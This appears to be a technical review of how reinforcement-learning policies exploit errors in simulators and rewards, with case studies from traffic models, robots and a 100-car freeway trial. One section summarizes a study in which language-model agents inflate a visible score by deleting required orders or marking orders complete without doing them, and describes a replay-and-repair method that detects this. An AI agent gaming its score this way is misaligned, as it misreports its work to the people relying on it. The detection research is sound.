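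Timor and colleagues also assume that small differences between the real and simulated states do not grow too quickly. Collisions break this assumption, since a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a crash.

Lobel and Parr show that a policy trained to be the best in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound. In the numerical example, that gap could reach 99.5 points out of 100.

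More basically, nobody can measure the worst error over all states. Engineers usually know the average error on recorded data. To bound the value error from that average, they need to know how often the policy visits each situation compared with how often the data contain it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call the largest such ratio the coverage constant, and their bound is proportional to it. If a situation makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps and one in five of the policy's steps, the constant is at least 2,000. If the policy visits a situation that the data never contain, the bound gives no guarantee.

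Dann and colleagues propose training an adversary whose reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error, so that it seeks out the places where the simulator is most wrong. They then use what it finds to improve the simulator. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. As a test of a simulator, this search is much closer to what a trained policy will do than averaging the error over recorded data. The drawback is that the adversary has to act in the real system, which few people would accept on a public road.

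### Optimization bias

A simulator can be right on average and still overstate the value of the policy that engineers choose with it. Suppose ten policies are each worth exactly 50 in reality. Each policy's simulated score is independently off by 10 points, up or down with equal probability, so the average error is zero. The engineer picks the policy with the highest simulated score. At least one of the ten will almost certainly score 60, so she expects 60 and gets 50. With only two policies, the higher score would average 55.

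Muratore and colleagues call this the simulation optimization bias. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the average return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ over $n$ randomly drawn versions of a simulator, and let $J(\theta)$ be its average over all possible versions. The bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \ge 0$$

In every draw, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy, so the difference between their averages can never be negative.

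In one illustration, a person strapped into a catapult does not know whether the planet is Mars or Venus, and sets the spring to keep the expected flight as low as possible. Optimizing over 30 random draws of the planet gives a bias of about 0.9 metres, which shrinks as the number of draws grows.

Unlike random noise in the rewards, a simulator's errors stay the same throughout training, so the algorithm can favor policies that benefit from them. When comparing the four scores, engineers should therefore expect a positive simulator term from any imperfect simulator after optimization. It doesn't prove that the policy found a major bug. Engineers can remove part of this bias by scoring the chosen policy in newly sampled simulators that weren't used in training, but errors that all the simulators share will remain.

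People who tune simulators face the same bias. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise settings and kept the one whose scores best matched reality, which raised the correlation between simulated and real success rates from 0.18 to 0.844. The sliding exploit gives a good reason to believe the improvement is real. But they chose the setting using the same nine policies and the same room that they used to report the correlation, so the correlation would probably be weaker for other policies in other rooms.

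### Repairing one flaw and replaying the actions

Most engineers don't have all four scores. A cheaper test repairs one suspected flaw, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the score survives.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) uses this test to label the behavior of language-model agents. An agent must reconcile a set of orders with delivery records. It sees a score equal to the fraction of orders in its report that it has marked complete. Two of its tools are deliberately too permissive. One can remove required orders from the report, and the other can mark an order complete without any work on it.

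The labeling program replays the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and checks that they lead to the same final state. It then undoes one kind of manipulation in that state, for example by restoring the removed orders, and recomputes the score. If the score falls, that manipulation had inflated it.

Three scripted runs show why the repair is necessary. Each has a visible score of 1.0, but only three of the six orders are correct.

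| What the agent did | Visible score | Real progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but made mistakes in three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Did three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Did three orders and removed the other three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who compared only the visible score with real progress would treat all three alike. That would be a serious mistake, because in 60 unscripted runs by a small language model, 12 had a manipulation that raised the score, while 29 were honest failures that also had scores above their real progress.

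The test has limits that Kezendirane partly acknowledges. It shows what raised the score but not whether the agent took a shortcut deliberately or was confused. It also works only for flaws that someone has thought of. Agents could inflate the score in a third way, by adding easy orders that nobody had asked for, which needed a separate fix. Finally, the result does not settle whether the reward or the environment was at fault, because one could argue either that the score should have counted all the required orders or that the tool should not have let the agent remove them.

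Replaying actions is harder in a physical simulator. If an engineer makes the fences solid and replays the delivery robot's motor commands, the robot hits the first fence, and every later command was chosen for a position it never reached. The replay is informative until the two runs differ. After that, the engineer has to let the policy choose new actions, which is ordinary rescoring.

Researchers can test how well such a diagnosis works by planting the faults themselves. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose such a benchmark in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. One planted fault makes a traffic-light controller switch its signals back and forth, which raises the number of cars it lets through per second while the queues grow. In another, the code is correct, but a controller trained on quiet traffic has to handle rush hour. A coding agent tries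 to repair each controller, and a protected copy of the environment scores the result. The benchmark has no results yet. It would also give full marks to a repair that works for the wrong reason, because the score doesn't depend on naming the cause.

### Scripted policies

A short script can sometimes isolate a fault without any training. To check the hide-and-seek agents' surfing, an engineer could script an agent to stand on a box, grab it and push forward. If the box moves, the simulator is wrong, whatever the reward was. Scripts can test a reward too. If a scripted car that parks on the ramp earns a higher average-speed reward than one that merges, the reward favors parking in that traffic.

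The script's result must be compared with an independent standard, such as conservation of energy or the known grip of a tire. Failure to reproduce the behavior is weak evidence that the simulator is sound, because an exploit may depend on timing that a trained policy has refined over millions of attempts.

The robot benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 runs a scripted demonstration in each random scene and scores the policy only where the demonstration succeeds, according to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of contact errors in robot benchmarks. This removes scenes in which the task is impossible, but it can't remove simulator errors that the script never triggers. A policy that grips an object differently from the script may well trigger them.

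### Randomizing the parameters

Domain randomization, which varies a simulator's physical parameters during training, can also be used to test the policy afterwards. The engineer keeps the policy and the reward fixed and changes one parameter at a time. If the score drops sharply when friction changes slightly, the policy depended on the original friction value.

Muratore and colleagues did this in simulation for two tasks, balancing a ball on a plate and balancing a pole on a cart. They varied parameters including the ball's mass, the friction, the delay before each action and the radius of a gear that drives the cart, and ran 360 simulations for every setting. Policies trained in a single version of the simulator were more sensitive to mass, friction and delay than policies trained in many versions. None of the policies was sensitive to the gear's radius.

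The single-version policies had solved both simulated tasks, yet they failed in all but two trials on the real ball-balancing device and in every trial on the real cart. Muratore and colleagues suspected the friction value in the ball task but did not confirm it. They explain that one could check by training policies at several friction values and, if none transfers, moving on to the next parameter, but that this quickly takes too much time. Randomization solved their practical problem but did not identify the error that caused it.

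A score that stays high under randomization is harder to interpret. The policy may be sound, the reward may be at fault, or every version of the simulator may contain the same error, as with the pushing force in hide-and-seek. To estimate how well a policy will transfer, Muratore and colleagues assume that reality lies within the range of simulators they sampled, but they concede that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine.

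### Moving to a second simulator

Errors that all versions of one simulator share may be absent from a simulator that other people wrote. *E2E-Fly* (2026) describes a drone training system that moves each policy from its training simulator, VisFly, to another, AirSim, before any real flight. One purpose is to find biases specific to VisFly.

However, a policy can fail in the second simulator for several reasons. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that parameters fitted to a robot in one simulator may not carry over to another, because the two solve the equations of motion differently. The policy could then fail because those parameters fit the robot poorly in the second simulator. *SimEX* (2026) uses a second simulator as a stand-in for the real robot. Its control programs almost never succeeded there at first on a barcode-scanning task, but they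 did much better after one trial and one repair, so at least part of the initial failure came from mismatches that were easy to correct.

For traffic, Chen and colleagues compared SUMO with CityFlow, a faster and simpler simulator built for training traffic signals. They ran two experiments, one varying network congestion and the other network size. Each experiment had 300 settings, combining five car-following models, six levels of driver aggressiveness, five levels of tolerance for small gaps when changing lanes, and two road networks. They ran each setting nine times, for 2,700 runs per experiment. Vehicles had the same routes in both simulators, and the traffic lights followed a fixed program, so no learned policy was involved.

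The comparison used eight measures. Six were typical differences in travel time, waiting time, cars per lane, queued cars per lane, speed and acceleration. The other two compared how cars were spread over the network, one for all cars and one for queued cars. All eight were significantly greater than zero in every setting of both experiments.

The significance tests reveal little about how much of the difference comes from the choice of simulator, because they have no baseline comparing SUMO runs with each other. SUMO's drivers behave partly at random, so two SUMO runs with different random seeds would also differ. None of these measures can be negative, so even a tiny difference in every run pushes the average above zero.

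For the reference driver settings, the difference in travel times between SUMO and CityFlow was about twice as large in a congested network as in an uncongested one, but speeds and accelerations differed more in the uncongested network. Two simulators can therefore agree fairly well on one quantity that a reward might use and poorly on another. Chen and colleagues also put SUMO's version of the default car-following formula into CityFlow. This generally made no significant difference, so the disagreement must come largely from elsewhere. Lane changing is one possible source, since CityFlow's cars change lanes only to follow their routes, while SUMO's also do it to overtake.

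Chen and colleagues decline to say which simulator researchers should choose, and their experiment could not have settled the question. If a policy scores 95 in one simulator and 60 in the other, its real score might be 95, 60 or 30. The more detailed simulator is not necessarily right, because someone has to set its extra parameters and may get them wrong. The disagreement does prove that at least one simulator is wrong about something that affects the score.

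Agreement between simulators can also mislead, because they may share the same flaw. The default drivers in SUMO and CityFlow both derive from Krauss's collision-avoiding formula, so a learned driver that relies on other cars to brake in time could do well in both. *SimVerity* (2026) reports a similar case outside traffic, in which two simulators tested whether agents' plans would work on physical devices. The simulators never disagreed when both produced a result, and they shared the same physical failures. Requiring plans to pass in both seemed to reduce the risk slightly, but only because the second simulator's clock was too coarse to test some of them.

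### A few real trials

Only measurements from the real system can decide between two simulators, and fairly few may be enough. The review *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that runs a policy in matched pairs of real and simulated trials, estimates the simulator's bias from the pairs, and uses that estimate to correct many more simulated trials. This gives a valid confidence interval for real performance with 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials than engineers would need without a simulator.

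The saving depends on how well the simulated outcome of a trial predicts the real one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that when the correlation was low, adding simulated trials to this method gave no more precision than the real trials alone. Even when the correlation is high, a simulator can rank policies well and still give the wrong size for the simulator term in the four-score table. For example, the same review mentions a learned video simulator that underestimated how often robot policies succeeded, although its results had a correlation of 0.86 with real ones.

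The correction also applies only to the policies and conditions that the engineers measured. If they retrain the policy after finding a fault, the new policy may encounter situations that the paired trials didn't include, so they have to measure the bias again.

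## Does a calibrated traffic model stay valid when a learned driver optimizes against it?

Transportation engineers usually calibrate a traffic model to compare a few designs, such as two timings for a ramp signal, and the simulated drivers behave much as usual in all of them. Training a learned driver demands far more of the model. In the ring-road experiment with Flow, the policy controlled its car for 2,250 steps in every run, so a thousand runs contain more than two million decisions. The training algorithm reinforces whichever decisions lead to high returns in that particular model.

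Defenders of calibration can argue that a calibrated model is the best available description of a road, and that a policy that drives roughly like a person will seldom leave the conditions the data cover. Critics reply that, as Chen and colleagues noted, engineers check system-wide totals, such as travel time, while a policy learns from what happens around it at each moment.

Critics argue that a calibrated model can match traffic counts and travel times but get individual gaps and accelerations wrong. They add that several sets of parameters can fit the same aggregate data, and that recordings of human traffic don't show how people would react to a driver they have never encountered.

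### Right totals, wrong drivers

Bishi, Bowman and Miller (2026), in *Beyond corridor averages*, simulated twelve hours of traffic on 1.4 kilometres of a four-lane California freeway and compared the results with data from five detector stations. The average error was 1.83 percent for flow and 15.9 percent for speed. The low flow error is not very surprising, because they set the rate of arriving cars in each lane from the observed counts. The speed error was larger even though they also set drivers' desired speeds from observed speeds.

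The errors were larger than average in places that would matter for a merging policy. At the third station, the speed error was about 12 percent in the fast lane and 21 percent in the slow lane, where cars enter from the ramp. In a separate comparison, an engineer with only vehicle counts could not have chosen between the Intelligent Driver Model and an older formula, because their flow errors were almost identical (2.12 and 2.11 percent). Their speed errors were 12.6 and 17.2 percent.

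In the published settings, Bishi and colleagues gave every driver a desired time gap of 3 seconds, which limits steady traffic to fewer than 1,200 cars an hour in each lane. One real lane carried about 1,750, and the simulated counts came close to that, so the flow error does not reveal the mismatch with the settings. Either the simulated cars followed each other much more closely than the settings specify, or the published settings are incomplete.

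*The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration methods on a common benchmark. The smallest test uses a 1.3-kilometre road with a ramp, 400 vehicles and eight minutes of synthetic data. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Error in counts | Error in time gaps between cars | Error in speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default drivers | 5.06 | 30.7 | 39.8% |
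| Genetic algorithm | 4.40 | 23.4 | 9.6% |
| Random perturbation (SPSA) | 3.59 | 23.5 | 18.1% |
| Simulation-in-the-loop search | 3.71 | 18.1 | 5.2% |
| Bayesian fit to trajectories | 5.93 | 27.8 | 32.9% |

The table partly supports both sides. Calibration can clearly help, since the best method cut the speed error to about an eighth of the error with SUMO's defaults. But the two methods that did best on counts were nearly tied on counts, even though one had more than three times the speed error of the other.

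Hickert and colleagues also found that a 10 percent change in a setting that engineers normally leave out of calibration could more than double the speed error. One such setting is the simulator's time step, which in SUMO also sets drivers' reaction time by default. On a full-size model of a Tennessee interstate, the calibrated simulations did not reproduce stop-and-go waves at all, so a policy trained there to smooth such waves would not encounter any.

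### Calibrating on trajectories

The obvious remedy is to fit the model to the movements of individual cars. For *Bi-scale Car-following Model Calibration for Corridor Based on Trajectory*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2023) filmed a street in Madison, Wisconsin, with two drones for 70 minutes and extracted 4,946 vehicle records. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model in three ways: to individual accelerations, to average travel time and fuel consumption, and to all of these together. The table gives the parameters for small vehicles, and the errors are mean squared errors.

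| Data used in fitting | Acceleration error | Travel time error | Desired time gap | Standstill gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerations | 0.54 | 9.14 | 1.13 s | 4.0 m |
| Travel time and fuel | 0.80 | 6.97 | 1.59 s | 4.4 m |
| Both | 0.57 | 5.21 | 2.26 s | 6.0 m |

The model fitted to accelerations did worst on travel time because small errors accumulate. If a simulated car accelerates by 0.1 m/s² too little for 10 seconds, it ends up 1 m/s too slow and 5 metres behind. The model fitted to totals had the worst accelerations, as the critics would expect. It also had a larger travel time error than the model fitted to everything, although travel time was one of only two quantities it was fitted to. The search probably stopped at a poor solution, so the comparison partly tests the search algorithm.

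The parameters matter more for a learned driver than the errors. At 10 m/s, the desired gap is about 15 metres for the first driver and nearly 29 for the third. All three describe the same street on the same evening with the same formula, and the first and third reproduce accelerations almost equally well. A policy trained to merge among drivers like the third would find nearly twice as much room as one trained among drivers like the first.

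Trajectory data have errors of their own. The best-known collection, NGSIM, consists of vehicle positions that a US research program extracted from video ten times a second. Acceleration is the second derivative of position, so small mistakes become enormous. If one position is wrong by 10 centimetres and its neighbors are right, the calculated acceleration at that moment is wrong by

$$\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.1^2} = 20 \text{ m/s}^2$$

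which is about twice the acceleration of gravity. Researchers therefore smooth the data, as Hickert and colleagues do when they use NGSIM. But smoothing also removes real events. If a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second, a two-second average shows a mild 1.5 m/s², and braking of this kind is what decides whether a cut-in ends in a collision.

Long and colleagues blame this kind of noise for their first model's maximum acceleration of only 0.49 m/s². In *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, Treiber and Kesting (2013) tested how measurement errors, smoothing and sampling rates affect calibration. They found that fitting a model to gaps is more robust than fitting it to speeds. Fitting it to accelerations is presumably even less robust.

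### Many parameter sets that fit

Even with more accurate data, more than one set of parameters may fit. *Calibration of Vehicular Traffic Simulation Models by Local Optimization* (2025) calls fitting a model to traffic counts underdetermined, since a simulation can match its input data without matching real traffic dynamics. Depending on where queues form, too many cars with relaxed drivers can produce the same counts as fewer cars with aggressive ones, or the reverse.

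Trajectory data narrow the choice of parameters but do not settle it. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, asked whether someone watching one car follow another could work out the follower's parameters. In theory this is possible for four common models, including the Intelligent Driver Model, apart from special cases. With moderate measurement errors, however, all four models had clearly different parameter sets that produced nearly the same motion.

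One can see why from the Intelligent Driver Model's formula. In steady traffic at speed $v$, acceleration is zero, so the gap is

$$s = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}$$

If the speed $v$ hardly varies, the data determine only the sum $s_0 + vT$, so a larger standstill gap $s_0$ with a shorter time gap $T$ fits just as well. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, studied 63 people in a driving simulator, but speeds varied too little to estimate $s_0$ and $T$ separately for each type of vehicle ahead.

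### A merge that is safe in only one model

Suppose an engineer calibrates a model with data from free-flowing traffic at 20 m/s. Cars are 5 metres long and the desired speed is 30 m/s. Two sets of parameters fit equally well:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill gap $s_0$ | 2 m | 6 m |
| Time gap $T$ | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Gap at 20 m/s | 35.7 m | 35.7 m |
| Flow per lane at 20 m/s | 1,770 cars an hour | 1,770 cars an hour |
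| Gap at 3 m/s | 6.5 m | 9.9 m |
| Room at each end of a car that merges at 3 m/s | 0.75 m | 2.45 m |

The engineer happens to choose set B, and a policy trained in that model learns to deal with a jam by steering straight into the middle of the next gap. In the model, the policy can be off by a metre and still have almost a metre and a half to spare. But if the real drivers resemble set A, which she could not have determined from the calibration data, the same error causes a collision.

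An engineer who knew both the speed and the count of cars in the jam could have told the two sets apart, because at 3 m/s set A carries about 940 cars an hour in each lane and set B about 720. This is a good reason to calibrate over the full range of conditions, but doing so won't distinguish every pair of models.

If half the drivers keep a time gap of 1 second and the other half keep 2 seconds, the average gap at every speed is the same as in set A. In steady traffic, this mixed population and set A therefore produce the same vehicle counts, average speeds and travel times. At 20 m/s, however, half the drivers in the mixed population leave gaps of 24.6 metres and the other half leave 46.9 metres, while every driver in set A leaves 35.7 metres.

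If the policy merges into the middle of a gap at 15 m/s, a follower who reacts after a second and then brakes at 2 m/s² closes 11.25 metres before the speeds match. Identical drivers leave 15.4 metres behind the merging car, which is enough. The mixed population's short gaps leave only 9.8 metres, so the follower hits the car unless he brakes harder. Training among identical drivers does not reward a policy for waiting for a longer gap. Only data on individual cars would reveal the difference between the two populations.

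### Drivers who have never met the policy

Even a perfect record of human traffic would show only how people respond to one another. The best evidence that they treat automated cars differently comes from 25,906 scenes recorded by Waymo's automated cars. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched these scenes for human drivers changing lanes in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the automated car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles.

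The median cut-in gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the automated car and 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. The difference remained when the researchers compared only cut-ins at similar speeds. Cut-ins with gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the automated car, at 9.1 percent against 14.4 percent for human drivers. A policy trained among drivers calibrated on human traffic may therefore face more cut-ins at 5 to 10 metres than it did in training. The researchers suggest that people may be exploiting a car they know will yield, or may simply have learned that it brakes reliably.

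The paper gives a median of 12.1 metres for the smallest distance between the cars during the whole lane change, which is larger than its median gap at one moment of the lane change. This is impossible if both were measured as described, so at least one measurement must differ from its description. The study also did not record rejected gaps, so part of the difference could come from which gaps were available.

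Other research also finds that people follow automated cars more closely, but the findings conflict on how smoothly they drive. *MetaFollower* (2024) reports that, in Waymo's recordings, drivers behind automated cars kept shorter time gaps and drove more steadily than those behind human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues summarize research on such recordings as finding shorter time gaps but more volatile driving.

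The driving-simulator experiment by Chen, Jiang and colleagues gives the defenders of calibration some support. As the share of automated trucks in the traffic rose from 20 to 80 percent, the share of following time that people spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1 percent. The drop came from people following trucks much more often, since they had always left more room behind trucks, though it could be mistaken for growing caution. Their behavior behind each type of vehicle did not change detectably, so a model with separate parameters for cars and trucks could have predicted the result. But every truck was automated, so we cannot tell from the experiment how people would have treated the same trucks with human drivers.

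Neither study involved a policy that had learned to exploit other drivers. Waymo's cars are cautious, and the simulated trucks followed a fixed formula. If a learned driver regularly cut in five metres ahead of human drivers, they might brake, refuse to make room or start avoiding it. Their reaction might also be different after a year than in the first week.

Calibrated models can also be inaccurate in emergencies. Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Berghaus and others (2021), who calibrated four car-following models on routine driving and then surprised the drivers with an emergency. All four models underestimated how hard people braked. This error makes simulated followers less able to prevent a crash than real ones, so calibration errors do not always make a policy look safer than it is.

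### Simulated drivers scored for realism

Some researchers train neural networks to imitate recorded drivers instead of using formulas with a handful of parameters. The main test of such models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a model must generate 32 different 8-second continuations of a recorded scene with up to 128 road users. The score depends on how probable the real road users' behavior is under the model. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists nine components of the score, which cover how vehicles move, how they interact and whether they stay on the road, with extra weight on collisions.

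The most recent results are from the 2025 leaderboard. SMART-R1 scored 0.7855, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), and its closest rival, TrajTok, scored 0.7852, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). A constant-velocity model gets 0.3985, so the lower part of the scale means little. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO on the 2024 version of the test. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but learned drivers seem to imitate people better than SUMO's formulas do.

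It is unclear whether traffic models that score higher at predicting recorded scenes are also better to train against. The scored simulations last eight seconds, which is long enough for a lane change but not for a queue to form. The recorded scenes also contain few of the odd maneuvers a learning policy will try. For the ANYmal D robot, better predictions of recorded motion did not lead to better policies, and nobody has shown that they do so for traffic models.

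A result in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) suggests that a more realistic driving model can be a less competent driver, even in ordinary scenes. The paper compared a model that imitates human recordings with policies that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitator had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.68 to 0.725, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. A learned driver that trains among such imitators may encounter crashes that real drivers would have avoided.

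The realism score is becoming a training target. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward for simulated drivers. This may well produce better drivers, but the score is then a proxy reward, and the drivers can raise it in ways unrelated to how people would respond to a newcomer.

### Recalibrating where the policy goes

A more direct approach is to collect data in the situations that the trained policy learns to reach. The engineer trains a policy, lists the situations it visits often but the calibration data rarely contain, measures how people behave there, refits the model and trains again. She repeats this until a new policy no longer leads to unfamiliar situations. None of the calibration studies discussed above takes this step, so we can still only reason about how well it would work for traffic.

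For a dangerous maneuver such as the five-metre cut-in, the engineer could put people in a driving simulator and let the policy cut in front of them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues needed about 65 minutes for each participant, which is manageable. They warn, however, that parameters from driving simulators do not transfer directly to real roads. In one comparison they cite, drivers responded more slowly and braked less in a simulator than in real traffic. That bias is fairly welcome here because it makes a dangerous policy look worse.

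### Testing every set that fits

Engineers can also use Bayesian calibration, which produces a probability distribution over parameter sets instead of a single best set. *A Bayesian Programming Approach to Car-following Model Calibration and Validation* (2023) applies this method to traffic. Engineers can then draw a few hundred sets that fit the data and test the policy in each. In the merging example, they would find that the policy is safe with set B and unsafe with set A, and they would know they needed data from a jam.

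Lin and colleagues, by contrast, chose the ranges for their traffic randomization themselves. Ranges from data leave out drivers who would contradict the counts and keep combinations that no one would have thought of. The policy could also train on all the sets, although it might become too timid if some are far from reality.

As with randomization, a flaw in the formula, such as instant reactions, remains in every version. The engineer should therefore include several formulas and preferably a learned model. The method also depends on good data. In Hickert and colleagues' benchmark, the Bayesian fit did little better than SUMO's defaults on speeds and worse on counts, though unlike the other fits it was not tuned to that road.

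### An experiment that could settle it

None of this evidence comes from a direct test of whether optimization makes a calibrated model less valid. To run such a test, researchers could calibrate several models of one freeway merge, some on vehicle counts and travel times and others on trajectories. They would train a policy in each model and save copies at several stages of training. Before any trial with people, they would publish each model's prediction of how often the policy comes within, say, 1.5 seconds of a collision. The policies would then merge among human participants in linked driving simulators, and the safest ones would later do so on a closed track.

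The experiment needs two comparisons. The first is an ordinary design change, such as a new ramp signal, to check that the models predict ordinary changes accurately. The second is a scripted automated car that is as unfamiliar to people as the learned one but was not trained in the model. If the predictions are equally wrong for both cars, the error comes from people reacting differently to automated vehicles. If the predictions are accurate for the scripted car but increasingly optimistic for the learned car as its training continues, the policy is exploiting the model.

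If the model predicts near-collisions in 2 percent of merges and the true rate is 4 percent, researchers would need roughly 1,100 merges in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference between two groups. With 20 merges per participant, that is about 55 people, fewer than took part in the study of automated trucks. Repeated merges by the same person are not independent, so the study would need more people than that, but a university laboratory could probably still recruit them.

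## What happened when policies trained in simulation were tried on roads and robots

Engineers have moved a few policies from simulators to a motorway and to robot arms. In the best-documented cases, they found the worst reward errors in simulation, where a car that crashes or stops for no reason is easy to spot, and fixed them before running the policy on hardware. Most of the failures on hardware came from simulator errors or ordinary software faults. This is some evidence that simulator errors determine whether a policy works on hardware more often than reward errors do, though the published cases are few and probably not typical.

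### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a group of universities and car makers, put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The project aimed to damp stop-and-go waves and so save fuel for everyone on the road. Human drivers steered, and software controlled only the speed. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software on 97 of the cars was a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

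The team, which included some of Flow's developers, trained this policy in a simulator that replayed recorded drives, rather than in SUMO. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) explains that a full model of the highway would have run slowly and needed careful calibration. The training data came mainly from 60 westbound drives, totaling 8.8 hours, in an instrumented car that recorded its speed. In the simulator, a lead car replays one of these recordings on a single lane. The car controlled by the policy follows it, and 24 more cars follow behind. These obey the Intelligent Driver Model, with parameters that let small disturbances grow into waves.

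The main drawback of recorded traffic is that a replayed car cannot react to the learner. This matters little when the replayed car is in front, because drivers seldom react much to the car behind. The learner mostly affects the cars that follow it, and their response depends on the formula that controls them. Jang and colleagues say the method needs no calibration. That is true of the lead car, but someone still had to choose the followers' parameters, such as a time gap of 1.24 seconds.

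A single-lane simulation also leaves out drivers who cut in when the learned car opens a gap. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in simulation for a related policy that the fleet did not use. They added lane changes fitted to data from the highway, with learned cars making up 4 percent of traffic. The gain in miles per gallon fell from 20 to 15 percent on the recording with the strongest waves and from 17 to 8 percent on another. It rose by about two percentage points on the two recordings with the smallest gains, so leaving out lane changes did not always overstate the policy's benefit.

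### Five versions of the reward

Jang and colleagues describe how their reward changed and what went wrong each time, which few research groups do.

| Version | What the reward penalized | What the policy did in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learned car's fuel use and acceleration | Crashed to avoid further penalties, and left large gaps |
| 2 | The same, plus gaps outside a permitted range | Still crashed, and usually made fuel economy worse |
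| 3 | As in 2, but with the fuel use of the 24 cars behind included | Stopped crashing, but kept the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | The same, plus a small penalty for large gaps | Kept reasonable gaps |
| 5 (deployed) | Fuel use, acceleration, gaps outside the range, and departures from a recommended speed | Kept reasonable gaps |

In the last two versions, miles per gallon for the whole line of cars rose by 23 percent. The table can't isolate the effect of any one change, because the policy's observations also changed between versions and the third version looked further ahead. But no repair to the simulated physics explains why the cars stopped crashing.

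Stopping was another problem, because a stationary car burns hardly any fuel and neither does the queue behind it. Jang and colleagues call this the "degenerate energy-optimal solution", and it is the same failure as the car parked on the ramp. They prevented it partly with a rule outside the reward, which overrode the policy and made the car accelerate if the gap ahead exceeded 120 metres or six seconds of driving, whichever was larger. Another rule braked the car when it got too close, which at 30 m/s behind a car of the same speed meant closer than 30 metres. The reward penalized the policy whenever either rule took over. Without that penalty, the rules could have hidden a policy's tendency to stop.

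The team also made a less obvious correction, training on a smoothed average fuel model rather than an accurate model of one car. In an accurate model, fuel use jumps where the gearbox shifts, and an optimizer can exploit the jumps by varying its speed instead of driving steadily. That might really save fuel in that particular car, but it would be a bad strategy in traffic made up of many different cars. The fuel model was part of both the simulator and the reward, and a more accurate model of one car would have made the training worse.

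One reward problem lasted until the final simulated tests. On a free-flowing road, the policy trained for congestion improved fuel economy by more than a third but cut the average speed by 28 to 34 percent. The team kept this policy for speeds below 60 mph (97 km/h) and used a second one above that.

### What the policy was allowed to do

The deployed policy controlled braking and acceleration only indirectly, by choosing the speed setting and one of three gap settings for the car's factory cruise control. Another program kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's speed over the previous second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. The policy did not observe the distance to the car ahead, because some of the vehicles did not make it available.

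These limits made the test safer but less informative about the simulator. If the policy had learned to rely on other drivers reacting unrealistically, the factory system might have kept anyone from noticing.

The faults that Jang and colleagues list from the test week have little to do with rewards or simulated drivers. On Monday, when five cars were trying out the policy, the speed setting went to 59 mph when a car had stopped completely. The policy was meant to run only westbound, and an early version of the software judged direction from changes in GPS latitude. Small GPS errors could make a stationary car seem to be heading the wrong way, which would switch the policy off in the traffic it was designed for. On Thursday, the server that recommended speeds responded slowly or not at all. The team recorded no problems on Friday, when all 100 cars were running.

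### What the cameras measured

A row of 276 cameras tracked every vehicle along 6.8 kilometres of the highway. Jang and colleagues could not know what traffic would have done without their cars, and they considered the days too different to compare directly, so they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. Those close behind varied less in speed and used less fuel per second.

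In slow traffic on Friday, they also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations. The measure was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. It grows with the square of the area the data cover on a graph of speed against acceleration, so that area was about 16 percent smaller near the controlled cars.

The fuel result is weaker than it looks. Vehicles near the controlled cars were also slower, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it uses just as much per kilometre. A car at 10 m/s that burns 1 millilitre a second and a car at 12 m/s that burns 1.2 both use 100 millilitres per kilometre. The fuel figures also come from a model applied to the camera data, since nobody measured the other drivers' fuel use. The vehicles close behind a controlled car may also have been in denser traffic to begin with.

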